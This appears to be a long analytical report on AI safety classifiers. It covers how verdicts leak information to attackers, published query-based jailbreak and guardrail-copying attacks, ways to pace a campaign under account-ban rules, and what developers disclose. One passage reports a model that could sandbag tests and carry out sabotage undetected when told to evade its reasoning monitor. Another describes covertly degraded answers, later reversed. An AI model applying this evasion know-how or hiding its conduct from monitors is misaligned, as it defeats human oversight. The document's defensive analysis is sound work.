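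Proofpoint's customers used the header to see how the filter had judged their mail. It could reach outsiders when a customer's mail server returned an undeliverable message with the header still attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which is low severity. The score in the header was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and the company said it played no part in catching viruses. Proofpoint also changed its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a newer engine that kept updating itself separately for each recipient.

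Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but its arguments have some force. They bear on a question Lowd and Meek had asked fifteen years earlier, whether knowledge that defeats a classifier today will still be useful tomorrow. With a new rule every five minutes, the filter would change 288 times while an attacker spent a day copying it. But the new rules needn't change how it judges most messages, and the copy would still be useful for those. Proofpoint's argument about the intermediate score is less reassuring, because a score that only tends to rise and fall with the verdict can still show an attacker which changes help.

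Proofpoint told customers how to stop undeliverable messages from coming back with scores attached, and said they could also remove the header without making the filter less effective. The company had therefore been exposing scores for its customers' convenience that the filter didn't need to expose. AI developers are in a similar position with the scores they give government testers, which are safe to share only as long as the testers keep them private.

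### Findings on AI safeguards

Recent research suggests that commercial safeguards leak information in much the same way. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that the attack Davies and colleagues ran using only the classifiers' verdicts took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against GPT-5's input classifier. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

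Each verdict carries at most one bit, so 660,000 of them amount to no more than 83 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. An attacker evidently doesn't need to know much about a classifier to get past it, but he does need to send nearly as many queries as all of Anthropic's paid attackers together sent against one of its earlier designs. Money clearly wouldn't stop him, though account bans might. Skill is also an obstacle, at least for now. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute withheld some details when it published.

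Attackers can also copy a safeguard's behaviour. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) imitated the safeguards of ChatGPT and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only their replies. They matched the safeguards' rules more than 92 percent of the time, for less than $85 by their own accounting. They measured this on their own sets of test prompts, and the copies may do worse on borderline requests, which an attacker would most want to practise on.

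Researchers built a layered safeguard and attacked it. Their attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time when they could tell which layer had stopped them, and 33 percent of the time against a system that gave them no feedback while they prepared. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of knowing which layer refused. It does suggest that a developer gives attackers useful information by letting each layer refuse in its own style, as commercial services often do.

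### What survives unlimited questions

If a developer answered every question truthfully and never closed an account, an attacker could eventually learn anything that affects the verdicts he cares about. Once he had found a scale along which to vary his requests, he could locate a threshold with ten or twenty questions. He could also infer the written policy, since a policy summarizes verdicts.

The exact weights would probably stay secret, because a classifier with a billion 16-bit weights contains up to 16 billion bits and each verdict reveals at most one. But an attacker can do without the weights, as he could with Lowd and Meek's yes-or-no filters, and the attack on the two commercial systems succeeded with a tiny fraction of that many bits. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not the complete defense that developers sometimes suggest. It still has some value, because the attacker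 has to query the system instead of calculating an attack from the weights, and the queries can be counted.

An attacker who finds the line between refused and allowed requests doesn't always get what he wants. With a safety margin as wide as Fable 5's, a request that only just passes may be far from anything dangerous. He gains more if he finds a way to make a dangerous request look like one that passes.

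Some secrets would stay hidden however many queries an attacker sent. One kind is a rule that requires an exact match, such as the password-like rule in Lowd and Meek's example. The proof of employment that verified security professionals supply can work this way. Earlier queries also can't reveal a random value drawn fresh for each request or a change the developer hasn't yet made.

Some safeguards leave no trace in the replies. A rule that flags an account for a person to review next week doesn't change today's verdicts, so an attacker can't find it by probing the classifier. If the company eventually closes the account, the attacker learns only that something in perhaps thousands of requests led to the closure. Quietly giving worse answers to suspicious requests would also hide the verdict, but honest users as well as attackers would then have to judge the quality of each answer to find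 out whether they had been flagged.

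## Slowing down and catching people who probe

An attacker who learns from a safeguard's verdicts needs a lot of them. The attack that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. A developer can make each reply less informative, limit how many replies one person gets, or use the record of requests to find the attacker. All of these measures also affect honest users, sometimes badly enough to rule a measure out.

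### Replies that tell the prober less

Anthropic's replies can take thirteen forms, so each one can carry up to 3.7 bits of information. If every layer refused in the same words, a reply would have only two forms and carry at most one bit. The prober would still learn that he had failed, but not which layer had stopped him.

The refusals would also have to take equally long, which is harder. An output classifier sometimes stops an answer partway, so hiding its role means holding back every answer until all the checks have finished. Users who now see a long answer appear word by word might have to wait half a minute for it, even though the secrecy matters in perhaps one request in a thousand. A biologist whose question the system blocks by mistake would also no longer learn which policy area caused the block. A developer could reduce this loss by giving the details only to verified customers.

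Delaying verdicts slows a prober who waits for each reply before choosing his next question. In the example with a secret threshold at one of 1,024 positions, he needs ten questions, so a one-day delay would make the search last ten days. But he can shorten the search by sending several questions at once. With three a day he needs 15 questions over five days, and with 31 a day he needs 62 questions over two days. Honest users would also wait a day for every answer, because answering a request reveals that the system allowed it. Delay is more practical for bans. If a company closes accounts once a week, the prober has more trouble working out which request led to the ban, though his account keeps working until it is closed.

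A developer could also make some verdicts wrong on purpose. If a share e of verdicts is wrong at random, each verdict carries at most 1 − h(e) bits, where h is the function used in the previous section to measure the information in a verdict. When one verdict in ten is wrong, h(0.1) is about 0.47, so each verdict carries at most about 0.53 bits. Finding one position among 1,024 takes ten bits, so the prober needs at least 10 / 0.53, or about 19, questions to be nearly certain of the answer.

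| Replies that are wrong | Bits per reply | Questions needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 19 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.19 | 53 |

A prober with a simple method would need more questions. If he asked each one five times and accepted the majority answer, he would send 50 questions and find the right position about 92 percent of the time.

That gain is small given the effect on other users. With one verdict in ten wrong, the system would block a tenth of harmless requests, a hundred times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for. It would also allow a tenth of dangerous requests, so an attacker could resend his request until it got through. The developer can avoid this by only introducing errors that block requests the system would have allowed. Each reply then carries up to 0.76 bits of information, and the prober needs at least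 14 questions. At an error rate that customers might accept, such as one in a hundred, noise adds hardly any questions.

Misleading replies work better against probing. The system gives a flagged question an answer that looks normal but is deliberately poor, rather than refusing it, and the prober has to judge the answer's quality to guess whether he was flagged. If he guesses right three times in four, he needs at least 53 questions (last row of the table). But an honest user whom the classifier flags by mistake also gets the poor answer and has no particular reason to distrust it. In medicine or laboratory work, acting on it could injure someone.

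### Running out of accounts

The UK AI Security Institute's 660,000 queries cost $330, or a twentieth of a cent each, so raising prices enough to deter an attacker would drive away customers first. A limit on the number of queries could slow an attacker instead. If each account could send 1,000 requests a day, one account would need almost two years for the campaign, though 95 accounts could finish it in a week. Few people chatting with a model would notice such a limit. A software company that serves its own customers through the model would need an exemption, which would give attackers a reason to steal its account.

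Companies can slow probing by banning accounts that are flagged repeatedly. The Institute, whose own accounts were exempt, says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier flags a tenth of the campaign's 660,000 queries and the company bans an account after ten flags. Each account would last about 100 queries, so the campaign would need 6,600 accounts. If the classifier flagged half the queries, as it would in an efficient search, the campaign would need 33,000.

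The rule for counting flags matters because the attacker can mix in harmless requests to look more like a customer. If the company closes accounts when more than 5 percent of their requests trigger flags, he can send one harmless request for every real one and stay just within the limit. At the same price, the whole campaign would still cost only about $660. A rule that counts the total number of flags avoids this problem but eventually catches legitimate heavy users. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day collects ten flags in about 100 days.

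Letting flags expire after a week would protect that customer, who would average less than one flag a week. But a patient attacker could stop at nine flags a week on each account, which allows about 90 queries, and finish the campaign in a year with around 140 accounts without losing any.

Security staff are harder to protect. In the study of American students who defend live systems against attack, models refused 12.2 percent of requests. If a company counted each refusal as a flag, a student would reach ten flags after about 82 requests, sooner than the attacker in the example. A company doesn't have to count every refusal, and it can give some flags more weight. But it can't tell this student from someone probing the system by the number of flags alone.

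Identity checks make lost accounts harder to replace. An attacker can automate opening 6,600 accounts with email addresses, but 6,600 identity documents are much harder to get. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* presents Trusted Access for Cyber as the way for people whose security work resembles misuse to continue it without disruption. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's community forum, a poster complained that having already verified an organisation's identity would not exempt its requests from the automated checks.

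Verification also excludes people who have no suitable documents or don't want an AI company to know who they are, and it can take a long time to set up. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

### Looking across many requests

An attacker who spreads a campaign over thousands of accounts still sends requests that resemble one another. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each exchange separately. It thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough to stop attacks like its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures against that attack.

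In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a simple rule based on more than one request. Their employer, the security company Lakera, runs an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. In late 2024 it collected about 280,000 prompts from 15,000 players, who faced randomly assigned models and defences.

Some attacks got past every check that looked at one prompt at a time. Pfister and colleagues estimated that closing a session after three flags would have stopped 75 percent of these attacks, because the player would already have been flagged three times. But they applied the rule to completed sessions, so the players had no chance to adapt to it. Someone who knew the limit could start a new session after two flags, unless the company counted flags by account or person.

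The estimate of how often the limit interrupts honest users is also uncertain, but probably too high. Pfister and colleagues had only single harmless prompts, so they combined them at random into sessions as long as the attackers'. Their strictest test drew on 60 prompts written to trigger false alarms, and few real people send one such prompt after another. They recommend choosing the limit by putting a value on both security and usability, since a lower limit stops more attacks but interrupts more honest sessions.

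Commercial developers already consider an account's history. OpenAI's Astra, for example, refuses more requests from accounts rated as higher risk. An attacker who probes from such an account learns where the stricter limit is. Any request that passes it will probably also work from an ordinary account, but the attacker learns less about the dangerous requests that only the ordinary limit would allow.

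OpenAI warns that its checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that don't seem to involve cybersecurity. It tells developers that its thresholds for suspicious activity apply to a customer's whole traffic, so a business that passes on requests from its own users could lose access because of what a few of them send.

To monitor this way, the company has to keep and compare conversations, or at least summaries of them. It can also mistake ordinary groups for a campaign. Thirty students working on the same exercise send similar questions from thirty accounts, and a firm that tests models may send the same prompts thousands of times.

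### Lasting protection or only delay

All these measures give the attacker more work. Whether secrecy has a lasting benefit for the developer depends on what happens after the attacker has done that work. Playing the two-area game, in which the developer can check for misuse in A or B but not both, over N periods can show this.

Suppose that the developer secretly checks only A, while attackers assume even coverage and attack A. It loses nothing at first. After T periods the attackers learn the truth and move to B, where every attack succeeds, and the developer loses 1.5 per period from then on. If it had published its mix of checks, it would have lost about 1 in every period. If it never notices that the attackers have moved, secrecy is better only when

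1.5(N − T) < N, which means T > N/3

The secret has to last for more than a third of the time the safeguard is in use. If the developer notices after d periods and switches to the published mix, secrecy is better when

1.5d + (N − T − d) < N, which means T > d/2

The length of time the safeguard remains in use, N, no longer affects the result, provided there is time to switch. The table gives total losses over a year of 52 weekly periods, in which the published mix would lose 52.

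| Weeks until attackers learn (T) | Loss if the developer never notices | Loss if it notices after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 53 |
| 3 | 73.5 | 51 |
| 10 | 63 | 44 |
| 20 | 48 | 34 |

In the right-hand column, secrecy reduces the developer's loss by T − d/2 compared with publishing. One more week of secrecy therefore reduces the loss as much as noticing two weeks sooner. But this reduction happens only once, and afterwards the developer loses 1 per period, as if it had published from the start.

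A developer could try to renew the advantage by secretly checking only B once it notices that attackers have moved there, and only A once it notices that they have returned. Each full cycle lasts 2(T + d) periods, and the developer loses 1.5d while attackers use B unchecked and 6d while they use A unchecked. The average loss per period is less than 1, the loss from publishing, only if T is more than 2.75 times d. If the developer takes a week to notice (d) and attackers take four weeks to learn (T), the average loss is 0.75, a lasting gain over publishing. If attackers need only two weeks, it is 1.25, which is worse than publishing.

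These plans are weak at detecting attacks on B. A developer that checks only A may first hear of them from a journalist or a victim. The published mix still checks B a third of the time, so it keeps producing evidence of such attacks. A developer with a secret plan would need another source of evidence, such as random reviews of past conversations or rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

Anthropic has set up a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. After Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic worked on its response for about two weeks. Its new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. If noticing and repairing a leak takes two weeks, keeping the plan secret is better than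 publishing it only if it stays secret for more than a week.

T is also shorter than it looks if attackers cooperate, because it is then the time the fastest attacker needs plus any delay before that attacker tells the others.

### How long experts have needed

Measurements of real safeguards give some idea of how long they delay attackers, although the measurements don't separate the effect of secrecy from that of better classifiers. In the most careful comparison, described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to break the first model and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second, for which they had to develop a new attack. The attacks they found on the two models worked about equally well.

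These are hours of skilled work, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. In AISI's data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so the improvement wasn't a side effect of more intelligent models.

Progress has also been uneven. Davies reported that his team took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak the latest models from different developers. In 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks the model carries out in several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final result because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

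The figures depend heavily on who is counting and what they count. Human attackers had spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers, with only one complete success, before the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack beat them. That total combines the time of many people, whereas the seven hours are the time one expert team spent on one model. Dividing one number by the other would not show how much stronger a safeguard had become.

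Even if attackers needed all seven hours, about one working day, to learn a secret plan, keeping it secret would beat publishing it only if the developer noticed and reacted within two days. Real attackers who lack AISI's experience, or who have to replace accounts as they go, would take longer. If nobody notices the leak, the secret would have to last for months to beat publishing, and few developers could count on that.

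AISI nevertheless argues that delay is valuable. The cost of building a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly, so dangerous abilities eventually become available in models with weaker safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the best models can delay this, and AISI calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can strengthen their rules and societies can prepare. Kerckhoffs's objection still applies to instructions that remain dangerous after the buffer ends, but a safeguard that held for only a year would still be useful if that year were spent preparing vaccines.

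### Telling users or switching silently

When a classifier blocks a request, the developer can send it to a weaker model. Telling the user about the switch reveals the classifier's decision, while hiding it makes probing harder but may lead honest users to blame themselves or the model for a poor answer. Anthropic tried both approaches in the same product in June 2026.

Anthropic notified users when Fable 5 passed their cybersecurity and biology requests to Opus 4.8, but gave them no such notice when it deliberately made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this limit would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic disclosed the limit only in a 319-page document, and protest began within hours of the launch.

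Anthropic has given a clear argument for hiding a safeguard. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand users' probing, while it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. This matches the theory of hidden rules, in which a threshold needs less of a safety margin if attackers don't know where it is. Goldman reported that when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. The company apologised and called its original decision to hide it the wrong tradeoff.

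The estimate of 0.03 percent understates how much the secrecy harmed honest users. Anyone working on AI models who got a poor answer had to wonder whether the model had weakened it on purpose, even if the classifier had never flagged them. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, told his followers that the company was cutting off his access "in an under the table fashion". The rule was aimed at engineers at rival AI companies, who are unusually well equipped to detect weakened answers because they can give the same task to several models and compare the results.

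Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change two days after the launch. Flagged requests about frontier development now go to an Opus model, like the other blocked requests, and programmers who use the model directly receive a reason for the refusal.

OpenAI had faced a smaller version of the same complaint in February 2026. Its documentation warns that the company may send requests resembling cyber misuse to GPT-5.2 instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, but users did not always learn when this happened. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user reported that the tool had become slower and felt different. The user turned on its logs and found the older model's name in the reply. This is a single anonymous post, so it doesn't show how often the switch happened. OpenAI had said it planned to notify users in all versions of Codex and show them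 how to get verified.

The post suggests that a silent switch can hide less from a capable attacker than from an ordinary customer. Someone who reads the logs learns the verdict as surely as he would from a notice, while someone who doesn't sees only a slower tool and worse code. To hinder probing with a silent switch, a developer also has to remove the model's name from the logs, match the two models' speed and bill for both in the same way, all of which would mislead paying customers about what they had bought.

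Notices also help the developer find its own mistakes. Silicon Canals reported that when Fable 5 launched, its biology classifiers sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to Opus 4.8. Users could see each switch, so they could complain about specific questions. If the switches had been silent, users would have seen somewhat weaker answers and mostly had nothing to report.

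## What developers publish and withhold, and what the law asks

Most of what outsiders know about a safeguard comes from documents its developer chooses to publish, mainly the system card, a long report that accompanies each new model. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safeguards at some length in system cards, papers and posts, and the two companies withhold much the same information.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, item by item

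The table lists the items a developer could reveal. The Anthropic column draws mainly on the January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and the OpenAI column on the system card for GPT-6 Astra. "Not stated" means the company describes the item without giving its content.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Published, including exemptions for some users | Published, including a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts |
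| Architecture | Both stages, the models behind them and the formula that combines them | Both tiers and what each does, with more detail in an internal report |
| Written policy | Blocked and allowed areas, with examples; full rules not stated | Blocked and allowed areas, with examples; full rules not stated |
| Test results | Successful attacks per query, refusals on live traffic | Refusal rates by subject, performance of the monitor |
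| Training data | How the company generates it; examples not stated | Types of source; examples not stated |
| Threshold | Target refusal rate in tests; value not stated | Not stated |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld, though a similar model is open |
| Verdict | Users see blocks, usually with the policy area | Users see blocks |

Both companies withhold the training examples, thresholds and weights, which an attacker would need to practise in private. Swire's reasoning also supports withholding these. The companies depart from his approach on test results, where he would have a company publish only totals until it had fixed its weak subjects. OpenAI breaks its jailbreak tests down by subject and by model. In tests of the models without their classifiers, Astra refused 98.2 percent of the severe biology attacks, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, refused 73 percent. An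 attacker can see in the same table that Luna did better on severe violence, at 89.3 percent.

Both companies also say which safeguards come with which model. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 has broad biology safeguards that also limit research with peaceful uses. The slightly less capable Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5 have the narrower set that Anthropic first used for Opus 5. Vaccine researchers and attackers can therefore both choose a model that is more likely to answer them. Anthropic justifies the narrower safeguards on Sonnet 5.5 by estimating that it would help less with developing new weapons than Opus 5.5. If that estimate is wrong, attackers could use the page to find a model that is more dangerous than Anthropic thought and has a weaker filter.

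### The Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best documented of these systems. Sharma and colleagues described the first generation in 2025. According to Anthropic, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time against one with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then offered rewards to members of the public who could break the system, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

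The second paper disclosed two broad kinds of attack that had beaten the first generation, along with a design meant to stop them. It also reported how much these attacks damaged the answers. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues treat the gap between the two attacks as a warning that attackers could find a method that does less damage.

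They give the training recipe in enough detail for another developer to copy it. The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange. A harmful answer can begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect them. The recipe therefore averages the probe's raw score over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), and gives each position t in the answer a weight

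w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. If the score is −1 in the harmless opening and 3 in the harmful part, the weights are about 0.02 and 0.98, so the probe learns almost entirely from the harmful part. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes the probe for a high score at any position.

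In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, where a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores them. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the result is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. The system refused 0.05 percent of exchanges, or about one in 110 of those that reached the second stage. An attacker can learn from the formula that he has to get past the probe and the classifier at once. He still can't calculate either score, because the probe reads activations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the classifier's weights are secret. Another developer can use all of this information with its own models.

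The paper compares four versions of the system.

| Version | Cost, first version = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

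These details allow some checks on the company's summary. Anthropic's post says refusals fell by 87 percent from the original system, which compares 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. The first row, Anthropic's later rebuild of that design, refused 0.073 percent, so the drop from there is about a third. The two middle versions refused less than the final one. These comparisons are not exact, because the versions protected different models and ran at different times. The details support the claim about cost better, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is a little under the 1 percent that Anthropic reports.

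The published definitions also matter for the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. The paper usually defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets answers to a majority of the target questions, but this claim requires answers to all eight, with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight, so it might count under the looser definition. The attacker estimated that it took him 30 hours to find. Against the first version, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours each.

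The paper describes the constitution but doesn't reproduce it. It also omits the examples themselves, the eight questions and the thresholds at both stages. Nearly all the missing items would help an attacker more than a reviewer. The constitution is the hardest to classify, because outsiders would need it to judge whether a refusal was a mistake or followed the rules.

Some of the first generation's other rules were public by May 2025, when Anthropic's safeguards plan said that some users could access models without the classifiers' restrictions and that more powerful classifiers searched for jailbreaks after they had happened. Knowing about these searches may deter some attackers, but they also learn from the plan that exempt users' accounts are worth stealing.

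### Saying where the line runs

Cybersecurity customers need to know in advance what a model will refuse, so Anthropic says more about its cyber policy than about its weapons rules. In its June 2026 account of Fable 5, Anthropic used a diagram to show the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers also block, but gave no number for the margin's width.

Anthropic believed that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then had reached only the margin or slightly beyond it, but outsiders can't confirm this without knowing where the margin ends. Anthropic did offer indirect evidence about one case, in which Amazon researchers had got the model to show how to exploit a flaw. It said eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence because anyone who has the report can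 repeat the test without learning where the margin ends. The public didn't have the report, so in practice the check was left to Amazon and to government testers, who Anthropic says judged the safeguards very strong.

Later system cards describe the boundary in words. According to the card for Claude Opus 5, the model may look for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same allowance for source code in September. The rule is useful even though it is public, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. Attackers would need to do additional work to turn a compiled program back into its source.

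A published rule also lets critics see its side effects. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, pointed out that this one favours companies that share only compiled programs, since outsiders can't use the model to find their flaws. He also reported that Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered 5 percent of the time on the coding benchmark FrontierBench with Opus 5, down from 42 percent, and that the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered there. If these figures are right, drawing the line where users could understand it also led to far fewer interruptions, although Anthropic changed other things at the same time.

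Anthropic couldn't be as open about nuclear weapons, because the government keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret by law. In 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff had tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from those about energy, medicine or policy, in a form that people outside the government could hold. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran it on hundreds of artificial test prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations with NNSA or see NNSA's classified material.

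Anthropic published the results of that test but not the indicators. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These three figures together show that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, since

0.052 × share harmful = 0.038

Worrying conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags up to 3 or 4 percent of harmless prompts could have flagged none of them by luck. Suppose it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 was worrying. Among a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

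Anthropic found false alarms after it started running the classifier on a share of live traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

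Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. This is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the test results and the method, developers get help building their own version, and the government keeps the knowledge behind the indicators. Secrecy does relatively little harm here, because few honest users need to ask detailed questions about building a nuclear weapon. In biology or computer security, the same arrangement would leave many more people unsure which questions are allowed.

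### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The overview says that Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own risk framework, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The overview gives few numbers. More are in the system card, which OpenAI has since corrected and extended several times, with a dated list of changes.

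According to the overview, Astra got better both at handling unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones. The card's biology results are less favourable on refusals of harmless requests. The card gives OpenAI's own scores, from 0 to 1, and those of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 0.943 | 0.998 |
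| OpenAI: dual-use requests handled safely | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| SecureBio: requests it wanted refused that were | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of harmless biology requests refused rose from 1.1 to 2.2 percent on OpenAI's test and from 1 to 4.7 percent on SecureBio's. The overview's claim rests on a broader set of conversations, so it can be consistent with these results. But a biologist who had read only the overview would have expected Astra to refuse her less often than the earlier model.

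The card also describes how the misuse safeguard works. Quick classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them read the model's activations, and in higher-risk uses the system can stop sending the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. If any quick classifier flags the content, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a model that identifies which policy category the answer falls into and blocks it if that category is high-risk. OpenAI's examples of what the monitor blocks beyond the model's own refusals include large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities by unverified users.

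OpenAI calls this part of the card a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's senior safety group and leadership used the full report to decide that Astra was safe to release. The company names the three disasters against which it tests its cyber safeguards: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems, and a break-in at international financial institutions with multibillion-dollar consequences. It shows its three scenarios for biological and chemical weapons, each with its own pathogen and type of attacker, only to selected outside experts. The difference makes sense because anyone could think of attacking a bank, while the choice of a pathogen and the obstacles to using it might teach a reader something new.

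The card reports that one part of the automated search for jailbreaks took about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics processor. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies. Four private firms could see which stage of the safeguard had blocked each attempt, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But the automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has since dealt with them.

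OpenAI reports using 200,000 hours of computing to search for flaws but doesn't say how many it found. In Anderson's model, outsiders need to know both how long the testers searched and how often they succeeded to estimate how soon the next flaw will turn up. Cunningham and colleagues publish both numbers, so a reader can calculate a rate and see how uncertain it is. An attacker would learn very little from OpenAI's count, particularly after the repairs.

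OpenAI was more forthcoming about a different weakness. Astra also has a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions. According to the overview, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being detected. The card also lists where this monitor doesn't run or can't pause a conversation. Few attackers gain from knowing this, because the monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model, not the user. Customers who give the model access to their systems need the information.

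### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some developers also publish the weights of their safeguard models. In 2023, Meta released the first version of Llama Guard, a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy written by its user and reasons about whether a text violates that policy. Google published a paper on the probes it developed for Gemini, but its customer product, Model Armor, is closed.

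Attackers can study an open classifier in full on their own machines. Meta warned that Llama Guard, as a language model, was vulnerable to prompts that could bypass it or change its behavior. Releasing a classifier still helps small companies that could never train their own and would often have no filter without it. It also allows outside testing that closed products rarely get, such as the attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed for three open detectors.

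An open classifier that reads a policy separates the model from the policy, which most safeguards combine, so an operator can keep the policy private even though the model is public. A private policy protects less than a secret cipher key does, because attackers can guess most of it, and a request that makes the model misread its instructions may succeed under any policy. If thousands of products use the same weights, one such request may work against all of them until each operator installs a new version. A developer running its own closed classifier doesn't have this problem.

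Astra involves both of OpenAI's approaches, because the card describes its safety reasoner as similar to the open model gpt-oss-safeguard. An attacker could practise on the open model without risking an account, then try what worked against the real one, since attacks often transfer between similar models. The real system also has the earlier tier of classifiers, a policy the attacker can't read and its own training, all of which should lower the success rate. OpenAI could measure how much by running attacks developed on the open model against the closed one. A high success rate would mean that keeping the reasoner's weights secret protects much less than it seems to.

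### Blacked-out passages and who reads them

Anthropic's risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, go further than a system card. Anthropic says they cover its protections as well as its models, including the safeguards on deployed products. It withheld one entire appendix from the February 2026 report.

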